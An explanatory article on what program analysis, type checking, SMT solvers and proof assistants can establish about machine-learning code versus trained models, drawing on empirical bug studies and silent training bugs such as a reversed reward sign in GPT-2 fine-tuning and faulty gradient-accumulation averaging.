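# Checking Machine-Learning Code and Checking the Trained Model: What Classical Program Analysis Can and Cannot Establish

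## What is the code, what is the model, and what would it mean to check each?

Program analysis and formal verification establish facts about software by examining its text or its mathematical meaning, whereas testing runs the software on chosen inputs and observes the outputs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes the use of formal methods on flight software and Windows device drivers. In a machine-learning system, there are two things to check. The first is the code, which consists of the scripts and libraries that people write to load data, measure errors and adjust numbers. The second is the model, the function that this code produces, which consists of the adjusted numbers and a rule for applying them to an input. Nobody writes those numbers, and a proof that the code is free of errors does not establish how the model behaves.

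### A small classifier, from data to deployment

Subramanian, Juarez and colleagues (2021), in *Learn the Basics*, list the stages of most machine-learning work: handling data, creating a model, optimising its parameters and saving the result. A cut-down version of the program in PyTorch's *Quickstart*, with two layers where the original has three, goes through all of them. PyTorch is a framework, meaning a library that supplies operations on arrays of numbers and computes the derivatives of whatever a programmer builds from them. The core of the script is short:

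```python
model = nn.Sequential(nn.Flatten(), nn.Linear(784, 512),
                      nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(512, 10))
loss_fn = nn.CrossEntropyLoss()
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=1e-3)

for X, y in dataloader:
    loss = loss_fn(model(X), y)   # forward pass and loss
    loss.backward()               # gradient
    optimizer.step()              # weight update
    optimizer.zero_grad()         # clear the gradient
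```

The data are 60,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled with one of ten classes, such as "Sneaker" or "Bag". The script shuffles them and loads them in batches of 64. Each batch is a tensor, which in this field means an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. The shape of a tensor is the list of its dimension sizes, here (64, 1, 28, 28) for 64 pictures, one colour channel, 28 rows and 28 columns. Flattening turns each picture into a row of 784 numbers, so the shape becomes (64, 784).

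Then comes the forward pass. The first layer multiplies the batch by a table of 784 × 512 numbers and adds 512 more, which gives shape (64, 512). The operation ReLU replaces every negative entry by zero. The second layer multiplies by a 512 × 10 table and adds ten numbers, and the result has shape (64, 10), one score per class for each picture. The class with the highest score is the prediction. All the adjustable numbers together, 407,050 of them, are the weights. If w stands for the whole collection, the network computes

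f_w(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

With one particular w filled in, f_w is the learned model.

At the start w is random, so the predictions are useless. The loss is a single number that measures how bad they are. Cross-entropy, the loss in this script, first turns the ten scores z into probabilities, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), and then takes −ln p_y, where y is the correct class. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.303. The first loss PyTorch prints for its three-layer version is 2.298, so that network's predictions start out about as good as guessing.

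The gradient of the loss contains one derivative per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. PyTorch's *Automatic Differentiation with torch.autograd* explains how the framework computes it. During the forward pass, the framework records every operation in a graph. When the code calls `backward`, the framework goes through the graph from the loss back to the weights and applies the chain rule at each operation. The derivative of one picture's loss with respect to the score z_j is p_j − 1 if j is the correct class and p_j otherwise. This is simple enough to check by hand. When all probabilities are 0.1, the derivative is −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. The optimiser then subtracts 0.001 times its derivative from each weight, which generally raises the correct score and lowers the wrong ones. PyTorch adds each new gradient to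 the stored one, so the code calls `zero_grad` to clear it between updates. One pass over the data takes 938 updates, the last on a batch of 32 pictures.

After a few passes the script saves the weights to a file, which holds only the numbers. To classify pictures, a program has to rebuild the two layers and load the numbers into them. For speed, the program's author may also use a network compiler, which translates the network's operations into fast code for particular hardware. PyTorch's own compiler is `torch.compile`. According to PyTorch, one of its components captures the graph of operations and another generates the code. The training pipeline is all the software that turns data into weights: data loading, model definition, loss, differentiation, optimiser and any compiler used in training.

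### Seeds and rounding

The starting weights and the shuffling come from a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. The same seed yields the same sequence of random numbers, but PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee that two runs with the same seed will end in the same weights across releases or platforms, or between an ordinary processor and a GPU, the kind of parallel chip on which most training runs.

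Much of the trouble comes from floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Around 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie 8 apart, so 100,000,001 has no representation and the processor rounds it to 100,000,000. Therefore

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

while

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

On paper the two expressions are equal. In the machine, the order of operations decides the answer.

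In the classifier, each of the 512 values in the middle of the network is a sum of 784 products, which a GPU adds in parallel groups. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) identifies the order in which the chip combines these partial sums as a source of differing results. The grouping depends on the routine that the mathematical library selects. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that libraries choose routines by the type of chip and the shapes of the matrices. One device will typically give the same result from run to run, but two types of chip may use different routines. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that multiplying a whole batch of matrices and taking the first result may not match, bit for bit, multiplying the first pair alone. A picture of a sneaker can thus get slightly different scores by itself than in a batch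 with 63 others. These differences are mostly harmless, but they matter when two classes are nearly tied or when a check requires exact equality.

Programmers can restrict PyTorch to deterministic algorithms, which are often slower. PyTorch then reports an error for any operation that is known to be nondeterministic and has no deterministic replacement. This setting does not prevent rounding errors or overflow, which happens when an intermediate result exceeds the largest number the format can hold. For example, the length of the vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰) is about 1.41 × 10²⁰, which fits in a 32-bit floating-point number. But PyTorch squares the components first, and 10⁴⁰ is too large for the format, so it returns infinity.

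### The classical tools

A formal check needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, such as "never divides by zero". A tool is sound if whatever it establishes is true of every actual execution, so it never declares a program free of an error that the program can make. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves correctly. As Urban and Miné explain, a sound tool must therefore rely on human help, restrict itself to some programs, or sometimes fail to approve a correct one. A warning about an error that cannot occur is called a false alarm.

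**Type checking** is the most familiar of these methods. Before the program runs, a type checker assigns a type to each expression and rejects combinations that do not fit, such as a number plus a piece of text. Python's ordinary annotations record only that something is a tensor. A more precise type can include the tensor's shape, as in *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026). There the type checker rejects a network in which a layer that outputs 512 numbers feeds one that expects 500.

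**Abstract interpretation**, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in the 1970s, is a form of static analysis: it examines a program without running it. It calculates with descriptions that each cover many values. In the simplest version, described in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, the analyser gives every quantity a lower and an upper bound that hold in any execution. Suppose a raw pixel lies in [0, 255] and the script divides it by 255. The analyser establishes that the result x lies in [0, 1] for all possible pictures, without running the script on any of them. Now suppose a later line divides by d = x − x·x + 0.1. The analyser calculates that x·x lies in [0, 1], so x − x·x lies in [−1, 1] and d in [−0.9, 1.1]. Because that interval contains zero, it warns of a division by zero. The warning is a false alarm, since d never falls below 0.1. It arises because the interval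 calculation treats x and x·x as though they could vary independently. More expressive descriptions, which keep track of relations between variables, can avoid some of these alarms but take more computing time.

Many everyday analysers are deliberately unsound. *In Defense of Soundiness* points to constructs such as JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code. An analyser that allowed for everything `eval` might do would raise too many false alarms to be useful, so practical tools often assume it does nothing.

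A **satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver** takes a logical formula about numbers or other data and looks for values that make it true. To prove a property, one gives the solver the property's negation. For example, let h = max(0, 2x − 1) with x between 0 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that h never exceeds 1. The solver looks for an x with h > 1 and finds that none exists, so the property holds. If the property were instead that h never exceeds 0.5, the solver could return the counterexample x = 0.9, where h is 0.8, and a programmer could try it out. The result depends on which arithmetic the formula uses. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* gives the example of a search routine that adds two positions in a list to find the midpoint. The sum causes no trouble with ideal integers, but with 32-bit integers 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ wraps round to a negative number, and the routine reads outside the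 list.

**Proof assistants** demand more from their users and can prove more. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, describe the type they used as a programming language, a language for stating theorems and a set of tools for constructing proofs, all in one. Their introductory example concerns the function ln(1 + eˣ). A programmer wants code for its derivative and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). The specification is that the code equals the derivative for every x. Working through the proof, the assistant, Lean, simplifies this to the goal

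1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which is false, and the right-hand side is the formula that the programmer should have written. A test at x = 0 would have passed, incidentally, since both sides equal one half there. Once a proof succeeds, a small program checks every step of it, so nobody has to trust the person or the software that found it.

**Translation validation** checks each translation a compiler makes. The alternative is to prove once that the compiler translates every program correctly, as the developers of CompCert, a C compiler, did with a proof assistant. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman argued in *Translation Validation* that such a proof must be redone whenever the compiler is revised, which discourages improvements. In their method, an analyser compares the source program with the compiler's output and produces either a proof that the output implements the source or a scenario in which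 the two behave differently. For the classifier, a network compiler might merge the first multiplication, the addition and the ReLU into one routine, and a validator would have to show that the routine computes the same function. "The same" must be defined beforehand, because if the merged routine adds the 784 products in another order, the two versions agree in exact arithmetic but can differ in their last digits at 32 bits.

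### Three claims about the classifier

All these tools need a claim to check, and a claim about "the classifier" can be about quite different things.

| Claim | Object | Must hold for | A counterexample would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shape error can occur | The code of the script | Every batch size, all values of the weights | A batch on which some operation receives tensors that do not fit together |
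| The computed gradient is the derivative of the loss | The code that differentiates | All inputs and all weights at which the derivative exists | A point at which the two differ |
| No picture within a small distance of a given picture changes class | The learned model | Every picture in that neighbourhood, one fixed set of weights | One slightly altered picture that lands in another class |

The shape claim must hold for the final batch of 32 pictures as well as the full batches of 64, and it doesn't depend on the values in the tensors. The gradient claim does involve values, but it covers all of them, whether the weights are randomly initialized or trained. It also takes the loss as given, since the framework can correctly differentiate a loss even if the programmer picked an unsuitable one.

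The claim about nearby pictures is called robustness. Let x̂ be the given picture, and let no pixel change by more than ε, say 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness means that for every x with |x_i − x̂_i| ≤ ε at each pixel i, f_w(x) and f_w(x̂) give their highest score to the same class. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use a similar claim, in which the outputs may change by at most a small δ. They stress that the claim covers inputs outside the data set. There are far too many pictures within these bounds to test one by one, but an SMT solver can search for a counterexample. Its formula contains the bounds on the pixels, an equation for each layer, the ReLU as a maximum, and the negation of the claim.

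The trained weights enter that formula as 407,050 constants. Rerunning the script with another seed changes these constants, so the robustness check must be redone. The proofs about shapes and gradients still hold because the code is the same. Robustness does not guarantee accuracy. A model that answers "Bag" to every picture passes the robustness check for every x̂ and every ε, so someone who wants a useful classifier has to specify more than robustness.

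## What bugs occur in machine-learning programs and frameworks?

A formal check finds only the kinds of error its specification describes, so its usefulness depends on which errors programmers make. Software engineering researchers study these errors by reading public records of bugs, mostly from GitHub, where projects keep their code, a history of changes (commits) and a list of reported problems (issues), and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For each bug, the researchers note a symptom, such as a crash, and a root cause, such as a tensor of the wrong shape. Some studies cover programs that use a framework, as the clothing classifier does, and others cover the frameworks themselves, where one faulty operation can affect every program that calls it.

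### Programs that call a framework

In *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018) made the first study of coding mistakes in programs written for TensorFlow, Google's framework. They read 500 Stack Overflow questions and, from 11 GitHub projects, the commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "wrong" or "crash". They found 87 bugs from Stack Overflow and 88 from GitHub.

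The most common cause, behind 44 of the 175 bugs, was a new TensorFlow release that made a program's existing calls invalid. All 44 raised an error. The ranking may partly reflect the history of one repository, TensorFlow's own collection of models, which supplied 40 of the 88 GitHub bugs. Mismatched tensor shapes caused 24 bugs, 21 of which raised an error. Of the 38 bugs caused by an unsuitable parameter or network structure, only four raised an error, while 23 appeared as poor accuracy, a high loss or other unexpected output.

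One of those four errors shows how far a symptom can be from its cause. A tutorial program calculated the cross-entropy loss from terms of the form y · ln p, where p is the predicted probability of a class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The program ran well on its original data, but it crashed after about 8,000 training steps when a user tried another data set. Once the network's predictions were confident enough, p reached 0 for a wrong class. In floating-point arithmetic ln 0 is minus infinity, and multiplying it by y = 0 gives NaN ("not a number"), which then spreads through later calculations. TensorFlow's error message pointed to an operation inside a layer, several lines away from the loss. The recommended fix was to add 10⁻⁹ to p before taking the logarithm.

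*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) widened the search to five frameworks: Caffe, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch. The researchers found 415 bugs in 2,716 well-rated Stack Overflow posts that contained code. They also randomly selected 100 commits with "fix" in the title for each framework and found another 555 bugs, 348 of them in programs that use Keras. Most of the bugs arose during data preparation, and crashes were the most common effect. Badly formatted data and faulty logic together made up more than 48% of the bugs.

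Islam and colleagues adapted the root-cause categories that Zhang and colleagues used in 2018, but the figures are hard to compare because the two studies define "structure inefficiency" differently. Zhang and colleagues used it for programs that run slowly, and counted three cases. Islam and colleagues used it for models that perform badly instead of crashing. Together with incorrect parameters and structures, it accounts for more than 43% of the bugs in their study. Some of the increase from 2018 must come from the new definition.

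Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, started from 564 GitHub projects that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. In a random sample of 100 fixes and issues, 97 were ordinary programming mistakes unrelated to deep learning. They therefore kept only fixes and issues containing at least one of 105 words such as "layer" or "tensor". After adding popular Stack Overflow questions, they read 1,059 artefacts (posts, issues and commits) and found 149 that described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners yielded another 226 faults. The resulting 375 faults fall into 92 narrow categories under five broad ones.

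The taxonomy deliberately leaves out the 97 ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong loop condition. Classical tools target exactly this kind of mistake, so the taxonomy alone gives too low an estimate of how useful those tools could be in a machine-learning project.

The first broad category, Model, covers the type of network, its size and its layers. One interviewee's team began with at least four layers in each half of its network and found that half as many worked better.

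The Tensors & Inputs category covers data with the wrong shape, type or format. One developer used a transposed tensor by mistake. Another loaded pictures with the colour channel as the first dimension instead of the last, and the program ran anyway. This could happen with the classifier, because its flattening layer would turn colour pictures of shape (3, 28, 28) and (28, 28, 3) into 2,352 numbers each, only in a different order.

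Training is the largest category. It includes the data and their preparation, the loss function, the optimiser and settings such as the learning rate (0.001 in the classifier's script). One interviewee reported that changing the learning rate by a factor of 10 or 100 could shift accuracy by 10% to 15%. Another needed a different loss function because the network predicted one class very well and the rest badly.

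GPU Usage covers programs that refer to the wrong device, fail to move data to the GPU or share state incorrectly between processes. The last category, API (application programming interface), covers calls to the framework's functions that break its rules, including calls that are missing or in the wrong place. Leaving `zero_grad` out of the classifier's script would be one such fault, and the script would still run to the end.

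### What the interviews added

The faults described in the interviews differed greatly from those in the public records on GitHub and Stack Overflow. Wrong tensor shapes came up 21 times in the public records and five times in the interviews, while too little training data came up only in the interviews, 14 times. Wrong labels came up once in the public records and 12 times in the interviews, and an ill-chosen network structure came up once and 15 times, respectively. No interviewee mentioned a fault in the API category. Humbatova and colleagues explain that developers can't usually solve a training problem by asking on Stack Overflow or opening an issue, so the public records mostly contain problems with code.

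The figure of 226 is a count of interview passages, and it is less reliable than it looks. Two evaluators tagged 297 passages, but in 196 cases only one of them had tagged a fault. A moderator kept 146 of these. The exact share of faults from interviews therefore means little, but a survey of 21 other developers supports the general pattern. Of those surveyed, 95% had run into problems with training data, and 78% of those said finding and fixing them took a lot of effort. Two thirds had run into wrong tensor shapes, and none of them rated the effort as high.

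These results suggest that the word "bug" covers two kinds of fault. A fault in the code makes the program do something the programmer did not intend, whereas a program with a fault in its data or training choices can do exactly what the programmer intended and still produce a bad model. For example, if one in twenty sneakers in the training set is labeled "Bag", the proofs about the script's shapes and gradients still hold, but the model learns from wrong answers.

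Whether program analysis can detect a fault depends on what someone has specified. Missing preprocessing, the most frequent fault in the taxonomy with 33 mentions, is an example. If the specification requires pixel values between 0 and 1, a script that doesn't divide by 255 violates it, and an analyser that tracks intervals could report the error. Without that requirement, raw pixels are valid input, and a weaker model may be the only sign of the mistake.

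### Bugs inside the frameworks

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, collected 250 bugs each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and the Java framework DL4J. The bugs came from merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers have accepted. More than half of the 1,000 bugs were visible to users during training.

Some bugs are small coding mistakes, such as a wrong sign. MXNet lets programmers use negative numbers to count positions from the end of a dimension, so position −3 in a dimension of length 10 means 10 + (−3) = 7. The faulty code subtracted −3 instead of adding it and got 13, which is outside the dimension. In PyTorch, a function for checking derivatives always created a table of 32-bit numbers, regardless of its input's precision.

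Shape errors inside a framework can go unnoticed because they don't always cause a crash. Of the 122 that Chen and colleagues counted, 80 led to a crash and 39 to incorrect behaviour without one. In one of the 39, PyTorch padded an image along the wrong dimensions, so later operations worked on the wrong values.

Large language models (LLMs) have added another layer of software on top of these frameworks. In *The Foundation Cracks*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 313 bug-fixing commits from 2024 in two libraries in this layer. Of these, 230 were in Transformers, which provides ready-made models, and 83 were in vLLM, which runs trained models efficiently.

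| | Four frameworks, 1,000 bugs | Two LLM libraries, 313 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| **Symptom** | | |
| Crash | 51% | 54% |
| Incorrect behaviour without a crash | 24% | 38% |
| Failure to build or install | 19% | 2% or less |
| **Root cause** | | |
| Incorrect algorithm | 15% | 30% |
| API misuse | 12% | 36% |
| Wrong type | 14% | 5% |
| Misconfiguration | 13% | 1% |
| Tensor shapes that do not fit | 12% | 2% |
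| API incompatibility | 3% | 12% |

API misuse means calling a function wrongly, for example with an unsuitable argument or without meeting a condition it requires. It accounted for 32% of the bugs in Transformers and 48% in vLLM. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the LLM libraries' own interfaces change quickly, but that the libraries inherit well-tested tensor handling from the frameworks below them, which would explain the fall in type and shape errors. Installation has also become easier, since most users now download a prebuilt package instead of compiling the code.

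Another group of tools divides training among many GPUs. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks for Large Language Models* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 308 bugs in three of them: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and nine in Megatron-LM. The main symptoms were again crashes, incorrect behaviour and failed builds. Hangs were rare, as they were in the earlier study by Chen and colleagues (three in 1,000), although Yu and colleagues present this as a contrast between the two studies.

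The usual causes were API misuse, configuration errors, incorrect implementations and missing checks on preconditions. Four other causes arise from the division of work:

- **Allocation.** DeepSpeed intercepted several functions that create tensors and placed the results on the right GPU. Its developers had forgotten two such functions, so tensors from those ended up on the ordinary processor.
- **Communication.** When a machine in a Colossal-AI run failed, the error did not reach the main machine, which went on reporting that everything was running normally.
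- **Distributed tensors.** A Megatron-LM operation assumed that a tensor occupied one continuous stretch of memory. After a transfer between devices this could be false, and the program crashed.
- **Concurrency.** A Colossal-AI process cleared a whole store of gradients after sending its part, although other processes might still need the rest.

In 48% of the repairs, the developers changed ten lines or fewer. Finding the lines to change could be much harder. For example, one DeepSpeed error appeared only with a very large model, eight 80-gigabyte GPUs and 1,024 gigabytes of main memory.

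### How far the counts can be trusted

All these samples include only bugs that somebody noticed, and nearly all include only bugs that somebody also fixed. A crash produces an error message at a known time, but a developer may mistake the effect of a slightly wrong gradient for that of a poorly chosen learning rate. Crashes therefore probably make up a larger share of recorded bugs than of all bugs, and errors that silently spoil training are the most likely to be missing.

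Keyword searches remove more commits. Jiang and colleagues started with 6,204 commits and used words such as "fix" and "error" to narrow them to 1,349 before anyone read them. This search would miss a bug repair with the message "update attention mask". Humbatova and colleagues searched only commit messages for deep-learning vocabulary, so they would have missed a repair to a training loop with the message "fix crash".

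Other gaps come from the researchers' choices of data. Zhang and colleagues and Humbatova and colleagues both excluded Stack Overflow questions containing "install" or "build", so the near absence of installation problems from their results does not show that such problems are rare. Experienced Stack Overflow contributors told Humbatova and colleagues that the site's questions come mostly from beginners and differ from those that coworkers ask each other. Chen and colleagues took the same number of bugs from each framework, drawing on 14 months of TensorFlow's history and 40 months of PyTorch's, so their totals do not measure how bug-prone each framework is. Yu and colleagues relied on issues that a project had labelled as bugs, closed and linked to an accepted fix. DeepSpeed labels failures of its automated release process differently, so such failures appear only for Colossal-AI. None of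 these studies covers companies' private training systems.

The labels also depend on the people who assign them. Researchers measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the first 5% of their material, Islam and colleagues had a kappa close to 0 and Chen and colleagues about 0.35. After training sessions and discussion, both teams got above 0.9. This shows that the raters in each pair learned to apply the same rules, but a team with different rules might sort the bugs differently. For example, Yu and colleagues treat "missing precondition" as a separate cause, while Jiang and colleagues count missing conditions before a call as API misuse.

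Researchers test debugging tools on benchmarks, which are collections of faulty programs, but these programs do not always represent real faults accurately. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined 490 faults from five benchmarks, one of them from the 2018 TensorFlow study, and found 305 that could be compared with their original posts or commits. They checked whether the faulty code, the repair and the training data matched the source, and whether the data were realistic. Of the 305 faults, 47 (15.4%) met all four conditions. After dropping the data conditions for tensor problems, they tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49.

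This result casts little doubt on the percentages in the taxonomies, because a bug can be diagnosed correctly and later reconstructed poorly. It casts more doubt on claims that a tool detects some share of "real" bugs. Better reconstructions are scarce. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites earlier work by Morovati and colleagues that found only 3.48% of GitHub issues and 2.93% of Stack Overflow posts about deep-learning faults to be reproducible.

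### Which check could catch which bug

None of these studies sorts its bugs by the kind of check that could catch them, so the sorting below is inferred from their descriptions of the causes. It pairs each cause with the least demanding check that could catch typical cases, though existing tools may not do so.

| Check | Causes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Type or shape check | Element types or dimensions that do not fit | 264 of 1,000 in Chen and colleagues; 23 of 313 in Jiang and colleagues |
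| Another static analysis | Incompatible API versions, missing imports, variables with a wrong or missing initial value | 98 of 1,000; 49 of 313 |
| Run-time check or test | Wrong configuration, unsupported hardware or system, incorrect algorithms | 372 of 1,000; 99 of 313 |
| Examination of the trained model | Too little data, wrong labels, ill-chosen network structure | 43 of 375 in Humbatova and colleagues |

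API misuse is missing from the table because it belongs in several rows. A type checker can reject text where a function expects a number, but it can't catch a case in TensorFlow where developers wanted only the dimensions of a JPEG image and called a function that also started to decompress it. The program gave the right answer but ran up to 50 times more slowly on some images.

The first row also has exceptions. If both dimensions of a picture are 28, transposing it leaves the shape unchanged, and a checker that compares only sizes will accept the result. To catch the mistake, the programmer would have to name the dimensions, such as height and width, and the checker would have to track those names.

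Static analysis of values could catch some of the numerical errors. Given only that p lies in [0, 1], an analyser would warn about ln p because the interval contains zero. This warning would have revealed the error before the first training step instead of after the 8,000th. After the repair, the argument of the logarithm lies between 10⁻⁹ and slightly more than 1, so the warning disappears.

Incorrect algorithms are the largest group in the third row. A test can compare an algorithm's results with known answers or with another implementation, and a proof assistant could establish correctness for all inputs if someone specified what the algorithm must compute. If the reference used in a test is wrong, the comparison can miss bugs. For example, the developers of vLLM often test it against Transformers, so an error in Transformers can be reproduced in vLLM without failing the tests.

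Tests also have to reach the faulty code. Chen and colleagues found that PyTorch 1.9's own test suite covered 64% of the lines and 24% of the branches. Jiang and colleagues found that tests had exposed only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs when developers introduced them. This count understates the value of testing because it leaves out bugs that developers caught before submitting a change, which need no later commit to fix them. Of 139 missed bugs that Jiang and colleagues could examine by running the tests, 32% were in functions that no test called, and 42% were in functions that tests called without the inputs that trigger the bug. For the remaining 26%, the tests ran the faulty lines and still passed.

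One of these accepted results came from a function in Transformers that enlarges a model's vocabulary table. The function replaced a table that multiplies its entries by a scaling factor with an ordinary table that does not. The test compared the shapes, which were correct, but did not check the kind of table. A static check that distinguished the two kinds could have found the error without running the model.

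No such improvement to the code checks would be enough for the last row. To find out whether 60,000 pictures are too few, or two layers too shallow, someone has to train the classifier and test it on pictures outside the training set. Inspecting the data beforehand can reveal some wrong labels, but not how much they harm the model. A single program can also have problems from several rows. Ahmed and colleagues point out that real faults often combine problems in data preparation, network structure and training settings. A developer may correct a shape error and find that the accuracy hardly improves because the labels were also wrong.

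## Which bugs let training finish but spoil the result?

A silent error produces wrong results without a crash or a warning. The loss usually still falls, and the run can look much like a healthy one.

Let g be the true gradient of the loss and h the vector that faulty code computes in its place. An update with a small learning rate η moves the weights from w to w − ηh, which changes the loss by about −η(h · g), where h · g is the sum of the products of matching entries. The loss therefore falls whenever that sum is positive. If g = (3, 1) and a bug turns it into h = (6, 0), the sum is 18 and the loss falls, although the second weight never changes. Later updates start from wherever the earlier ones ended, so the other weights can partly make up for the fault. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains why a low-precision number format does little harm by comparing training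 to "a sort of stumbling walk" that corrects itself in the next steps. The same tolerance hides bugs. If the code computes the wrong loss, a falling loss is even weaker evidence that training is working, since the optimiser is reducing the wrong quantity.

Bug-free runs also differ from one another, so a developer who sees a slightly disappointing score can't easily tell whether a bug or chance caused it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. They attributed one poor result to randomness and warned that a three-point gap in a summary-quality score might be mostly noise.

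### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues worked at OpenAI, where they trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a style that people preferred. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model r, learned to predict their choices. GPT-2 then went through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and adjusts its weights to raise the expected score. The score for a continuation y of a passage x was

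R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to y and ρ is the probability under the original model. The second term penalises text that the original model would have found unlikely, which keeps the output natural. The best possible model under this score gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

A bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The description implies that the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, leaving a score of −r − β ln(π/ρ). If two equally natural continuations have rewards of 1 and −1, and β is 0.5, the best model under the correct score is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to produce the first as the second. Under the faulty score, the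 second is more likely by the same factor.

The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a version of Toyota's Andon cord that would have let any labeller stop the training.

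Proving that the code differentiates the score correctly would not have caught this bug, because such a proof doesn't check whether the score itself is right. The missing specification was that, of two equally natural continuations, the one with the higher r must get the higher R. A test with two continuations could have checked this.

### An average of averages

Large batches need a lot of memory, so many programs use gradient accumulation. They process several mini-batches in turn, add up the gradients and update the weights once. The result should match a single pass over the full batch, apart from rounding.

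A language model's loss is normally the average over all the tokens it has to predict, a token being a word or part of one. If mini-batch i has m_i such tokens and a total loss of L_i, the full-batch loss is (L₁ + L₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …). Several training libraries instead took the average within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. This is wrong when the lengths differ:

| | Mini-batch 1 | Mini-batch 2 |
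|---|---|---|
| Tokens to predict | 2 | 8 |
| Total loss | 8 | 16 |
| Average loss | 4 | 2 |
| Correct weight of each token | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Faulty weight of each token | 1/4 | 1/16 |

The correct loss is 24/10 = 2.4, and the faulty one is (4 + 2)/2 = 3. The gradient has the same fault, so a token in the short text influences the update four times as much as a token in the long one. The error disappears when the texts have equal lengths, so a test that uses only such texts passes.

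*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) credits a 2021 report with discovering the problem, which Benjamin Marie rediscovered in October 2024. Daniel and Michael, who develop Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning language models, then tracked down the cause. They split the same effective batch of 16 texts into different numbers of accumulation steps and found that more steps always gave a higher loss. Accumulating in 32-bit precision made no difference, which counted against the popular theory that rounding was the cause. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the division had to be at fault.

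The proof that the faulty loss is always higher assumes that every text has the same total loss, so it does not hold in general. If the averages in the table were 2 for the short text and 4 for the long one, the faulty loss would still be 3 but the correct loss would be 3.6.

Developers mostly use gradient accumulation when the full batch doesn't fit in memory, so they rarely have the correct result to compare against. This may be why the error persisted for three years after the first report. Hugging Face adopted a fix within days of the Unsloth post. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, its training code now divides by the number of prediction targets across all mini-batches, but a custom loss function does this only if its author includes the count.

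The count was also wrong for some models. A model that predicts each token from the ones before it does not predict the first token of a text, but the code counted that token anyway. If each mini-batch in the table holds one text, the texts have 3 and 9 tokens, so the code would have divided by 12 instead of 10 and reported a loss of 2. The May 2026 change *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected this.

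### Copies that drifted apart

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion weights, which Hugging Face and its partners trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. The model was too large for one GPU, so the software split most layers across several, a method called tensor parallelism. But each GPU kept a full copy of the LayerNorm layers, which rescale values between the larger layers and hold less than 1% of the weights. These copies had to stay identical.

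The optimiser came from the DeepSpeed library and used gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training with Confidence* that a bug applied the clipping to the LayerNorm layers on the first GPU only. Suppose the limit is 1 and the gradient has length 4, so clipping divides it by four. If a LayerNorm weight is 1.00, its derivative is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, then under plain gradient descent the first GPU clips the derivative to 0.2 and lowers the weight to 0.98. The other GPUs use the full 0.8 and lower it to 0.92.

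Loss and accuracy looked normal, probably because each GPU's share of the split layers adapted to that GPU's copy of the LayerNorm weights. Merging the parts into a single file causes problems because the file can hold only one version of each LayerNorm weight. The developers discovered the divergence after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed about nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the error with a small model. Merging its copies changed the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 updates and by 4.7% after 4,000.

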